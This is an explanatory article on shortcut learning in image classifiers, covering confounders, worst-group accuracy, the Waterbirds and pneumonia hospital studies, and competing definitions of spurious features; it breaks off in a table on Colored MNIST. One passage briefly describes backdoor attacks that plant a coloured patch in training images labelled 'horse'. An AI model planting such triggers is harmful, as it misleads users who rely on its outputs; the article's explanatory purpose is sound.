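# Confounding variables and shortcut learning in image classifiers: background, texture and symbol cues

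## How an image classifier is trained and how its use of a cue is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters using example pictures that already have the correct label. The classifier can therefore come to depend on anything in those pictures that correlates with the label, including things its designer did not intend it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow standing on a beach. Researchers call this dependence on unintended cues shortcut learning.

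A cue is any property of an image that a classifier could use to predict the label. In a photo of a cow on grass, the cow's outline is one cue and the grass is another. Core features are the cues that designers intend the classifier to use, such as the animal, and shortcut features are cues they don't intend it to use, such as the grass. A shortcut feature often enters the data through a confounding variable, which is a common cause of both the cue and the label.

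### Training by average error

For each training image, the network outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function turns that output into an error score. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training changes the parameters θ in many small steps so as to lower the average score over the n training images:

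average loss(θ) = (1/n) × Σ −log p(correct label of image i | image i, θ)

This formula has no term for cues, so a designer cannot use it to specify that the network should go by the animal. If two networks both give a probability of 0.99 to the correct label of every training image, their average loss is the same, about 0.01, even if one goes by the animal and the other by the grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. The classifier's training data consist of pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird one or the other.

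### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem from images of 200 by 200 pixels, each showing a single star or moon. The training set contained 2,000 of each. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and moons in the top left or bottom right, so both shape and position predicted the label perfectly. A classifier could also have used the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

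They trained a small fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives input from every pixel, on these images. After five passes through the data, it classified 100% of the training images correctly. It also did well on new images made by the same recipe. This is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, in which the test images are drawn from the same source and in the same way as the training images. Researchers usually set one up by randomly splitting a collection into training and test images, and most benchmark scores come from such tests.

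The i.i.d. test could not separate shape from position, because the two were still correlated in the test images. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses images that differ systematically from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,000 new stars and 1,000 new moons and placed them anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A network that goes purely by position is right whenever a shape lands in one of its usual quarters, which is half the time, so 51.0% is what a position rule should produce. A network that had learned nothing would also score 50%, but the i.i.d. result rules out that explanation. If the experimenters had swapped the positions instead of randomising them, with every star in a moon's quarter, the position rule would have scored close to zero, and that test alone would have distinguished the two explanations.

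They also trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, on the same images with the same loss function. This network averaged the filter outputs over all positions, which discards most of the information about where a shape lies. It scored 100% both on the training images and on images with positions randomised. The two networks learned different rules from the same data and objective because their designs differed. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion piece by three of the same researchers, concludes that since location and shape both solve the training problem, nobody should expect a network to favour the one that people would pick.

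The convolutional network may have learned shape, but a rule that counts white pixels would pass the randomised-position test just as well. Detecting that rule would take another o.o.d. test, with the sizes randomised. In general, an o.o.d. test can only detect the shortcuts that its changes break.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

In the toy problem position predicted the label without exception. Real data are seldom so clean. Suppose instead that 5% of the stars and 5% of the moons lie in the other shape's quarters, in the training and test images alike. A network that goes mostly by position might then produce the following results on 1,000 test images (the figures are invented):

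| Shape | Position | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | usual for a star | 475 | 474 | 99.8% |
| Moon | usual for a moon | 475 | 473 | 99.6% |
| Star | usual for a moon | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Moon | usual for a star | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Each of the first four rows is a group, a combination of one label with one value of the shortcut feature. Researchers call images in the first two groups bias-aligned because the position indicates the correct label. They call images in the other two bias-conflicting because the position indicates the wrong label. Average accuracy is 95%, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, is 4%.

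The average accuracy is high only because the conflicting images are rare. With equal numbers in all four groups, the same network would score about 53%. The average training loss has the same weakness, since the conflicting images contribute only 5% of its terms.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, supply a real counterpart. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land scenes, and in the training set 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching scene. After one pass through this training set, a network trained on average loss reached 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% in its worst group. Training for much longer brought the figures to 97.3% and 60.0%. (Their test set held equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so they weighted the average back to the proportions of the training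 set. A plain count would have given the rare pairings far more influence.)

The researchers then changed the training objective to lower the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With the same short training, worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell slightly to 93.2%. The pictures evidently contained enough information about the birds, but lowering the average loss did little to make the network use it.

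Worst-group accuracy can reveal reliance on a cue only if someone has already thought of the cue and sorted the images by it. The score can also depend on which images are in a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a training method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data, but that its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of images inside the minority group changed. Nor does a low score show that the cue caused the failure. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images made by Sagawa and colleagues showed a waterbird on land, so a shortage of examples could account for part of the failure. To show that the cue is responsible, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the rest of the picture as constant as possible.

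### Four ways to measure reliance

The best-known experiment of this type tested Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head at the right number. With large blinders on, Hans gave 89% correct answers when the questioner was in view and 6% when not. When a questioner asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Machine-learning researchers now speak of "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model gets its answers from an unintended cue.

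The blinders took a cue away, and the prolonged stoop made the cue indicate a wrong answer. Experimenters similarly remove a cue from an image, show it alone, swap it for the cue of another class, or add it where it does not belong. These tests are meant to measure reliance, which is how much the model's decisions depend on the cue.

**Removing the cue.** If accuracy drops when the grass is removed from the pictures, the classifier was presumably using the grass. But a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill the hole, often with black, and the filling is itself a visual pattern that can affect the network's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The answers of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional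 network, shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the image covered, most of its predictions had little to do with the content. Its answers changed quickly even when the experimenters covered the least relevant patches first, so the changes were not evidence that the network relied on the covered regions.

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, divides the picture into tiles and can run with some of them left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer tested this way mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring transformers in such studies. Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches missing also reduced the problem, but the experimenter is then examining a different network from the original.

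Other cues, such as surface texture, cannot be cut out of an image along an outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppress texture with a smoothing filter. By their scores, the filter left about 52% of the texture information and 80% of the shape information, so it removed only part of the texture, along with some of the shape. A small drop in accuracy can also mislead, because a network that can use either of two cues may lose no accuracy when one is removed and the other still identifies the class.

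One way to test whether a classifier can use a cue is to show it the cue alone. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and covered the object in each with tiles copied from the photograph's background. Networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes labelled between 42% and 46% of these background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the background was often enough to identify the class. This does not show that the background decides the answer when the object is also visible.

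The same researchers also trained new networks on background-only images, and these networks reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy. The two experiments are easy to confuse because their numbers are close. Training on the cue alone measures its predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in the data. The result would be the same whether or not any network trained on whole photographs used backgrounds. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) similarly trains new classifiers on only the 5% or 10% of pixels that an existing classifier relies on most, to check whether those pixels carry a real statistical signal.

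A swap test combines cues that point to different classes, such as a star in the quarter of the image where moons usually appear, or an insect on a background taken from a picture of a fish. If the network's answer matches the background, it gave the background more weight than the object. Cutting and pasting leaves traces that can lower accuracy by themselves, so Xiao and colleagues made a control set in which each object received a background from a different picture of its own class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on the control set and 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. Only 6 of the 20 points lost are evidence that the network relied on the class of the background, because the other 14 were lost on the control set, where that class did not change.

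Even a well-controlled swap measures which cue the classifier follows when two cues conflict, and Burgert and colleagues argue that this is different from reliance. The classifier may follow one cue because it is more conspicuous in the edited image, but still rely mostly on the other in ordinary pictures, where the two agree. They instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains, but this has the same problems as removing a cue, so neither test seems sufficient alone.

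**Adding the cue.** Here the experimenter puts a mark, a word or an object into a picture where it has no business. (Some cues rule this out. Every shape on a canvas already has a position, so there is none to add.) Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested current vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, by pasting in text that suggests the wrong answer to a question such as whether the picture contains a dog. They build the control into the definition:

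reliance = error rate with a misleading edit − error rate with a matched edit that does not mislead

When an edit pastes in a word that names an absent object, the matched edit pastes in a word that names the object actually present. Both versions contain writing, so the subtraction cancels most of the effect of the writing itself. The scores also agreed with results on unedited photographs. For nine models not used to design the measure, ranking by reliance on pasted words gave nearly the same order as ranking by how often real handwritten stickers misled them (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match).

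When adding a cue has no effect, the model may be ignoring it or may be unable to detect it. LLaVA-1.5, an older model in the study, could not read the pasted label at all. A large effect shows what happens when the cue is present but gives little information about how often it will be present. Mohammad and Younis account for this by multiplying each model's reliance on the cue by the estimated share of questions on which the cue misleads, then adding the product to the model's ordinary error rate. By this measure, a model that any sticker can fool is still a reasonable choice for pictures without stickers.

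## How a confounder creates a spurious correlation in training data

A classifier can use a cue only if the cue and the label tend to occur together in the training pictures. This can happen even when neither affects the other, because a third variable, called a confounder, affects both. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so the two rise and fall together. When a confounder affects both the label and a cue that is not a core feature, the result is a spurious correlation.

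In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. If C is the confounder, S the cue and Y the label, the diagram is S ← C → Y, which statisticians call a fork. It has no arrow from S to Y, so changing the cue by hand does not change the true label.

### How much the cue reveals about the label

If the confounder C is the only connection between the cue S and the label Y, then S adds no information about Y beyond what C provides: P(Y=1 | C=c, S=s) = P(Y=1 | C=c).

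A classifier usually sees the cue without being told C. To find out how well the cue predicts the label in that case, we can split the pictures by their value of C and add up the parts:

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | C=c, S=s) × P(C=c | S=s)

The independence assumption lets us drop S from the first factor:

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | C=c) × P(C=c | S=s)

The cue now appears only in the second factor. It is evidence about the picture's origin, C, which is in turn evidence about the label. The correlation vanishes if the label is equally common at every value of C, because the sum then equals that rate regardless of the cue. It also vanishes if the cue is equally common at every value of C, because the cue is then no longer evidence about the origin.

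### Two hospitals and a metal token

In an invented example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. The first serves a district with a pneumonia outbreak, so 30% of its patients have the disease, compared with 5% at the second. Staff at the first hospital leave a small metal token on every scan, and staff at the second never do.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (token) | 300 | 700 |
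| Second hospital (no token) | 50 | 950 |

The hospital is the confounder, the token is the cue and illness is the label. Since the token identifies the hospital with certainty, the formula gives a 30% chance of illness with a token and 5% without. The correlation would be weaker, but still present, if the hospitals used tokens less consistently. If the first hospital left tokens on 90% of its scans and the second on 20%, the chance of illness would be about 25% with a token and 8% without.

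Medical studies often evaluate a classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The pooled data contain 350 ill and 1,650 healthy patients, which makes 577,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The rule "token means ill" ranks a pair correctly when the ill patient has a token and the healthy one does not, which happens in 300 × 950 = 285,000 pairs. It ranks 50 × 700 = 35,000 pairs incorrectly and ties on the other 257,500. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (285,000 + 128,750) / 577,500, or about 0.72.

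Within either hospital, the same rule does no better than chance. Every scan from the first hospital has a token and no scan from the second does, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC would also be 0.5 at a third hospital that always or never used tokens, and would average 0.5 if staff there used them at random. An i.i.d. test would not reveal this, because its scans come from the same two hospitals.

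### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai test scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

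The researchers trained a convolutional network on scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. They scored it on how often it ranked an ill patient above a healthy one. On new patients from both places, it scored 0.931, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The pooled score can exceed both because, by a rough calculation from the published rates, nearly three quarters of its pairs match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and the network can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital.

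The network scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training data. That is clearly below its internal test score of 0.931, but higher than the Indiana scores of networks trained only on data from the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756). I see no sign in these results that pooling made the network worse at a new hospital, though it did make the internal test a poor guide to its performance there.

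Indiana also differed from the other two in its patients and labelling, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not by itself show that confounding was responsible. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The table's second column is calculated from these rates in the same way as the 0.72 above, and the last two give the study's results.

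| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the formula gives no correlation between hospital and label, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the difference between the rates grew, its pooled score rose and its Indiana score fell. The fall is less certain than the rise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The lowest Indiana score was 0.641, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730.

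For this to happen, the network must be able to identify the hospital from the pixels. A separate network trained to do this was right on 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. One confounder can thus create many cues, and erasing the most visible one would leave the others.

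Mount Sinai had so much pneumonia partly because most of its scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also counted a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so identical patients might have received different labels at different hospitals.

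Using scans from a single hospital does not solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable test scans by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency scans. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's scans were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

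In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found the same problem in much newer models. They examined ten foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on general collections of microscope images of tissue. A simple classifier using features from one of them, Phikon-v2, could identify the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. They also classified each image by the images with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. When Phikon-v2's features led to a wrong answer, the closest neighbour of the wrong class came from the same centre as the image more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

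In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) then varied the confounding directly. They trained classifiers on the features of six foundation models, using slides from two centres, and raised the correlation between centre and diagnosis in five steps from none to the maximum. The number of training slides stayed the same, and the test slides never had the correlation. Accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, substantially in most cases, although two models lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer datasets. They also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that estimates each centre's typical effect on the features and subtracts it. ComBat lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 comparisons, perhaps because it also removed some information about the disease.

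### When the core feature is the common cause

Some confounders are features that a classifier should recognise, unlike the hospital in pneumonia classification. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives a diagram for the task of separating waterbirds from landbirds. The paper assumes that a bird's characteristics, meaning its appearance and abilities, influence where it lives and determine its label. The characteristics are therefore a confounder, because they cause both the background and the label, but they are also the core feature.

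(One could object that over evolutionary time the habitat shaped the bird. For any particular photograph, though, the duck already has webbed feet when it goes to the pond.)

The usual advice to hold a confounder constant or remove it doesn't work when the confounder is the bird's characteristics. A researcher can hold the hospital constant by comparing patients within it, since some are ill and others healthy. But pictures of birds with the same characteristics all have the same label, so there is nothing left to classify. In the formula, P(Y=1 | C=c) is 30% or 5% for the two hospitals, but 100% or 0% for the two kinds of bird. The confounder can't be removed from the pictures either, because that would mean removing the birds.

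A researcher can break the arrow from the characteristics to the background by finding or making pictures of ducks in forests. Sagawa and colleagues did this for part of their Waterbirds dataset. The bird still determines the label, but the background no longer depends on it.

### Spurious correlations without a confounder

A cue and a label that are independent in the world can become correlated through selection, when both affect which pictures enter the dataset. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) gives the example of people who photograph their dogs on walks and their cats on the sofa, although both animals go inside and outside.

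Suppose there are 1,000 opportunities to photograph each combination of animal (dog or cat) and setting (indoors or outdoors). People take 40% of the opportunities to photograph a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, and 10% of the others. The dataset then has 400 outdoor photos of dogs and 100 of cats, so 80% of its outdoor photos show a dog, although dogs made up only 50% of the outdoor opportunities.

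In the diagram, arrows run from both the animal and the location into a third variable, whether someone took the picture. Statisticians call a variable with two incoming arrows a collider. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) explains that holding a confounder constant blocks the connection through it, while holding a collider constant opens one. A dataset always holds this collider constant, because it contains only pictures that somebody took and kept.

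The correlation depends on which images are selected. Chaibub Neto imagines one database with cows from French farms and camels from Middle Eastern deserts, and another with cows from semi-arid Africa and camels from the Sahara. Green grass predicts "cow" strongly in the first database but more weakly in the second, because the semi-arid grassland dries out and turns beige for part of the year.

Shortcuts can also arise in a causal chain A → B → C, where no variable is a common cause, according to the survey. Zech and colleagues mention a medical case in which doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. The disease (A) leads to the treatment (B), which puts the tube in the image (C). A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and then miss emergency department patients who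 haven't been treated yet.

The formula for the fork also holds for this chain, with treatment in place of C: once we know whether the patient was treated, the tube gives no further information about the diagnosis. We therefore cannot distinguish a fork from a chain using only the correlations among the three variables, and we also need to know something about how hospitals work. The difference matters in practice. Because doctors everywhere use chest tubes, a network that relies on them may pass a test at a new hospital and still be of little use for diagnosis.

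A cue can match the label by chance. A mark that appears on each picture with probability one half, regardless of what the picture shows, has a 1 in 128 chance of dividing eight pictures perfectly by label. Among 1,000 independent marks of this kind, about eight would do so. With 20 pictures, the chance for each mark falls to about 1 in 524,000. Chance matches are therefore mostly a problem for small datasets and for rare classes within large ones.

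Sometimes a person plants the confounder deliberately, adding a cue to each image according to its label. Darlow and colleagues set one pixel in the top row of each training image of a handwritten digit to a fixed value, and the pixel's position encoded the digit. Accuracy on the test set was no better than guessing. Attackers use similar methods to create backdoors. For instance, they add a small coloured patch to some training images and label all of those images "horse", so that the trained network calls anything with the patch a horse. *Navigating* also mentions a harmless use, in which developers plant a pattern so that they can later prove a model is theirs.

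In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out what conditions a predictor must meet if its output would not change when only the cue changed. These conditions depend first on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They can also depend on whether the correlation comes from a common cause or from selection. For example, when the words of a product review cause readers to vote it helpful, common causes and selection lead to different conditions, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information. The experiments used text, not images.

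In most image tasks, what the label describes causes the pixels, as when pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. Both routes then have the same requirement, that predictions be independent of the cue among patients with the same true label. Ill patients with a token should have the same distribution of scores as ill patients without one, and the same applies to healthy patients. Predictions should not be required to match overall, because in the invented example even a perfect classifier would flag 30% of the patients with tokens and 5% of those without.

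### World-induced and sampling-induced correlations

Spurious correlations differ in whether they exist outside the dataset, as well as in which arrows produced them. *Navigating* calls a spurious correlation world-induced if it holds in the true distribution of observations, and sampling-induced if it arises because the data come from a different distribution. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures in a collection, its correlation with waterbirds is sampling-induced.

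Different causal structures can produce the same type of correlation. The fork in the bird example and the chain that leads to a chest tube both produce world-induced correlations, while selection, luck and planting produce sampling-induced ones.

The two-hospital example is harder to classify. The token is correlated with illness among the patients of those two hospitals, but it may not be across a whole country, where many hospitals use tokens and their pneumonia rates vary for unrelated reasons. A developer therefore has to decide which patients the classifier is meant for before determining whether the correlation is world-induced.

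Collecting a larger and more representative sample should weaken a correlation caused by how the images were sampled, but not one that exists in the world. A large, representative collection of bird photographs would still show most ducks near water. Breaking that correlation requires making the collection less representative on purpose, for example by including far more ducks on land than a birdwatcher would normally see.

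A world-induced shortcut is also harder to notice because it still works for most of the images the classifier classifies after deployment. It fails on the exceptions, such as an untreated patient with a collapsed lung.

### Two meanings of "confounder"

Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself. *Navigating* notes this and recommends keeping the word for the common cause. Both uses can occur in a single paper. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) draw a diagram in which a confounder affects both the diagnosis and a second attribute of the patient, but their description of the method calls the second attribute the confounder. For chest X-rays, that attribute is the patient's sex.

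Other papers use the term even more loosely. Darlow and colleagues call the background colour in the dog and cat pictures a "confounding signal", although their diagram shows selection rather than a common cause. De Jong and colleagues use "same-center confounders" to mean images of the wrong class from the same medical centre.

The looser usage has some logic. Under an older definition in epidemiology, a confounder only has to predict the outcome, be associated with the suspected cause and not lie on the path between them. A grassy background meets those conditions if the cow's appearance is the suspected cause and the label is the outcome. Chaibub Neto uses the term more carefully. He calls the landscape a confounder of the relationship between the label and the pixels because it affects the pixels and, through selection, is correlated with the label, though it does not cause the label.

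The instruction "remove the confounder" is ambiguous. It could mean erasing the metal tokens from a set of X-rays, or choosing patients so that both hospitals have the same pneumonia rate. In the study by Zech and colleagues, erasing the tokens would have left dozens of other regions that identified the hospital, while equalising the rates made the internal and external scores similar. In the bird example, the same instruction could mean removing either the background or the bird.

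The difference hardly matters for some methods. Müller and Berens repeat training images from the rarer combinations of diagnosis and attribute until the two are less correlated, which requires a record of the attribute but no knowledge of what caused the correlation. Their best results came from combining this resampling with a training penalty that separates information about the diagnosis from information about the attribute inside the network. But an engineer who balances the data by one recorded cue, such as the token, still needs to know whether the same cause added other cues to the images.

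## What separates a core feature from a shortcut feature

In a set of bird photographs, the bird and the background may both predict the label "waterbird", but only the bird is a core feature. Researchers have tried to define this distinction more precisely, some by comparing decision rules and others by sorting features, but their definitions disagree about some fairly ordinary cases.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

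A trained classifier is a decision rule that takes an image and returns a label. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules for a task into four sets, each contained in the one before, and illustrate them with their stars and moons example.

The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. One such rule answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel. Moons are white too, so it calls every image a star and is right half the time.

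Some rules label the training images correctly but fail on new images from the same source, which is known as overfitting. A rule that memorised all 4,000 training images pixel by pixel would make no mistakes on them, but would have no basis for labelling a new image of a star.

Some of the rules that fit the training data also pass an i.i.d. test. In the toy problem, a classifier could pass by using the shape, the number of white pixels or the position. The intended solution, which most people would say is the shape rule, also works on o.o.d. tests. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but are not the intended solution, such as counting pixels or going by position.

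This taxonomy does not specify which out-of-distribution tests a rule has to pass. The pixel-counting rule would pass some and fail others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no rule can work on all possible data, because any given correlation fails in some of it. Someone therefore has to choose the tests, presumably with an intended solution in mind. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that people mostly cannot write it down for complex problems, which is why networks are trained on examples.

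The sets are also nested only if the intended solution does well on the i.i.d. test. It does in the toy problem, where every shape is fully visible. In real photographs, some birds are hard to see, so a rule that uses only the bird may score lower than one that also uses the background.

### Definitions based on features

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines shortcuts in terms of features instead of rules. An image has many features, which may be raw pixels or attributes such as wing colour. A task maps some of these features, called inputs, to a target such as the label "waterbird". The relevant inputs, or core features, are those that belong to the intended way of solving the task. A number between 0 and 1 measures how strongly each input correlates with the target. A correlation of any strength is spurious if the input is not relevant, and a shortcut occurs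 when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

This definition requires someone to list the relevant features, but unlike the taxonomy of rules, it does not depend on which tests are chosen.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label in the training set. If water appears behind both waterbirds and landbirds, a model that predicts "waterbird" from water will get the landbirds on water wrong. ("Non-predictive" cannot mean that the attribute carries no information about the training labels, because then there would be no correlation to exploit. It presumably means that the attribute does not settle the label.)

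Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, use the term "bias attribute" and set two conditions. There must be an unintended rule that can recognise the attribute, such as a rule that reads the colour of a digit when the task is to name the digit. The attribute a must also leave almost no uncertainty about the label y, which they write as H(y | a) ≈ 0. H is the conditional entropy:

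H(y | a) = −Σ_a P(a) Σ_y P(y | a) × log₂ P(y | a)

If position predicts "star" or "moon" without exception, H is 0. If 5% of each shape lie in the other shape's quarters, H is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit without knowing the position. In the invented two-hospital example, knowing about the metal token reduces the uncertainty only from 0.67 to 0.58 bits.

The three definitions give different verdicts on these cues:

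| Cue | Uncertainty left about the label | *Navigating* | Ye and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, no exceptions | 0 of 1 bit | spurious | not spurious | bias attribute |
| Position, 5% exceptions | 0.29 of 1 bit | spurious | spurious | roughly a bias attribute |
| Metal token | 0.58 of 0.67 bits | spurious | spurious | not a bias attribute |

*Navigating* criticises Ye and colleagues for leaving out perfect correlations, arguing that a correlation's strength should not decide whether it is spurious. The stars and moons example supports this criticism, because the shortcut there relied on a perfect correlation.

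The narrower definition suits methods that sort images into groups by label and cue. If the cue never conflicts with the label, the conflicting groups are empty, so a method such as Sagawa and colleagues' has no conflicting images to learn from. *Navigating* notes that the same cue can be easy to handle with methods in which a person marks the parts of an image that the model should not use.

Excluding weak correlations seems harder to justify. In the cohorts that Zech and colleagues built, at least 90% of the patients at each hospital were healthy, so knowing the hospital was far from settling anyone's diagnosis, but the hospital still affected the network's scores. (For a rare disease, H is small whatever the attribute, so the condition makes most sense when the labels are about equally common.)

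The definitions also treat texture differently. Ye and colleagues list texture, backgrounds and secondary objects as non-essential features. In a later survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep texture on the list and explain that such features are spurious because they tend to change when the data change. But an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so a definition based on the object's parts would make skin texture a core feature.

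Geirhos and colleagues take a position in between. In their example, standard networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant". The researchers consider texture an important attribute of an object, but think the networks are wrong to treat it as the whole definition and ignore shape. Classifying each feature as relevant or irrelevant cannot describe this mistake, because the problem lies in how the network combines the features.

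### The correlation, the cue and the rule

Papers use the word "spurious" for three things: correlations in the data, cues in an image and rules in a model. In the two-hospital example, the correlation is the higher rate of illness among patients with a token, which anyone can find by counting, without training a classifier. The cue is the token on a particular scan. The rule is whatever makes a network raise its pneumonia score when a token is present, and finding it requires testing the network, for example by adding a token to a scan.

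Each of these can exist without the others. A scan from a third hospital may show a token even though tokens there are unrelated to pneumonia. A network trained on scans from the first two hospitals would still apply its rule and make mistakes because of it.

*UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label from the subset the trained model relies on. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of generated test images, calls a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. By that definition, the same background in a dataset could be spurious for one network but not for another.

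Nam and colleagues showed that a strong correlation does not always produce a shortcut. They used Colored MNIST, handwritten digits in which the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. On a test set with every combination of digit and colour equally often, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on images without the correlation. When they made colour the target instead, the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation.

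The correlation between colour and digit was equally strong in both tasks, but it greatly reduced accuracy in only one. The same happened with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class of object is matched to a type of image distortion. Accuracy at naming the object was 22.7% with the correlation and 80.0% without it, while accuracy at naming the distortion was 98.3% with it and 99.6% without it. Nam and colleagues call the damaging correlations malignant and the others benign. They explain the difference by how easily the network can learn each attribute.

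Whether an image is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting depends on the cue and the label, not on whether a trained network classifies it correctly. An image can be aligned for one cue and conflicting for another. If most waterbird pictures in a collection show water and carry a photographer's signature, an unsigned picture of a duck on a pond is aligned for background and conflicting for signature.

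Digits in ten colours make 100 combinations, only ten of which are aligned, so conflicting images make up 90% of a balanced test set. A rule based purely on colour would score 10% on it. The network's score fell as conflicting images became rarer in training:

| Bias-aligned share of training images | Accuracy on the balanced test set |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% |
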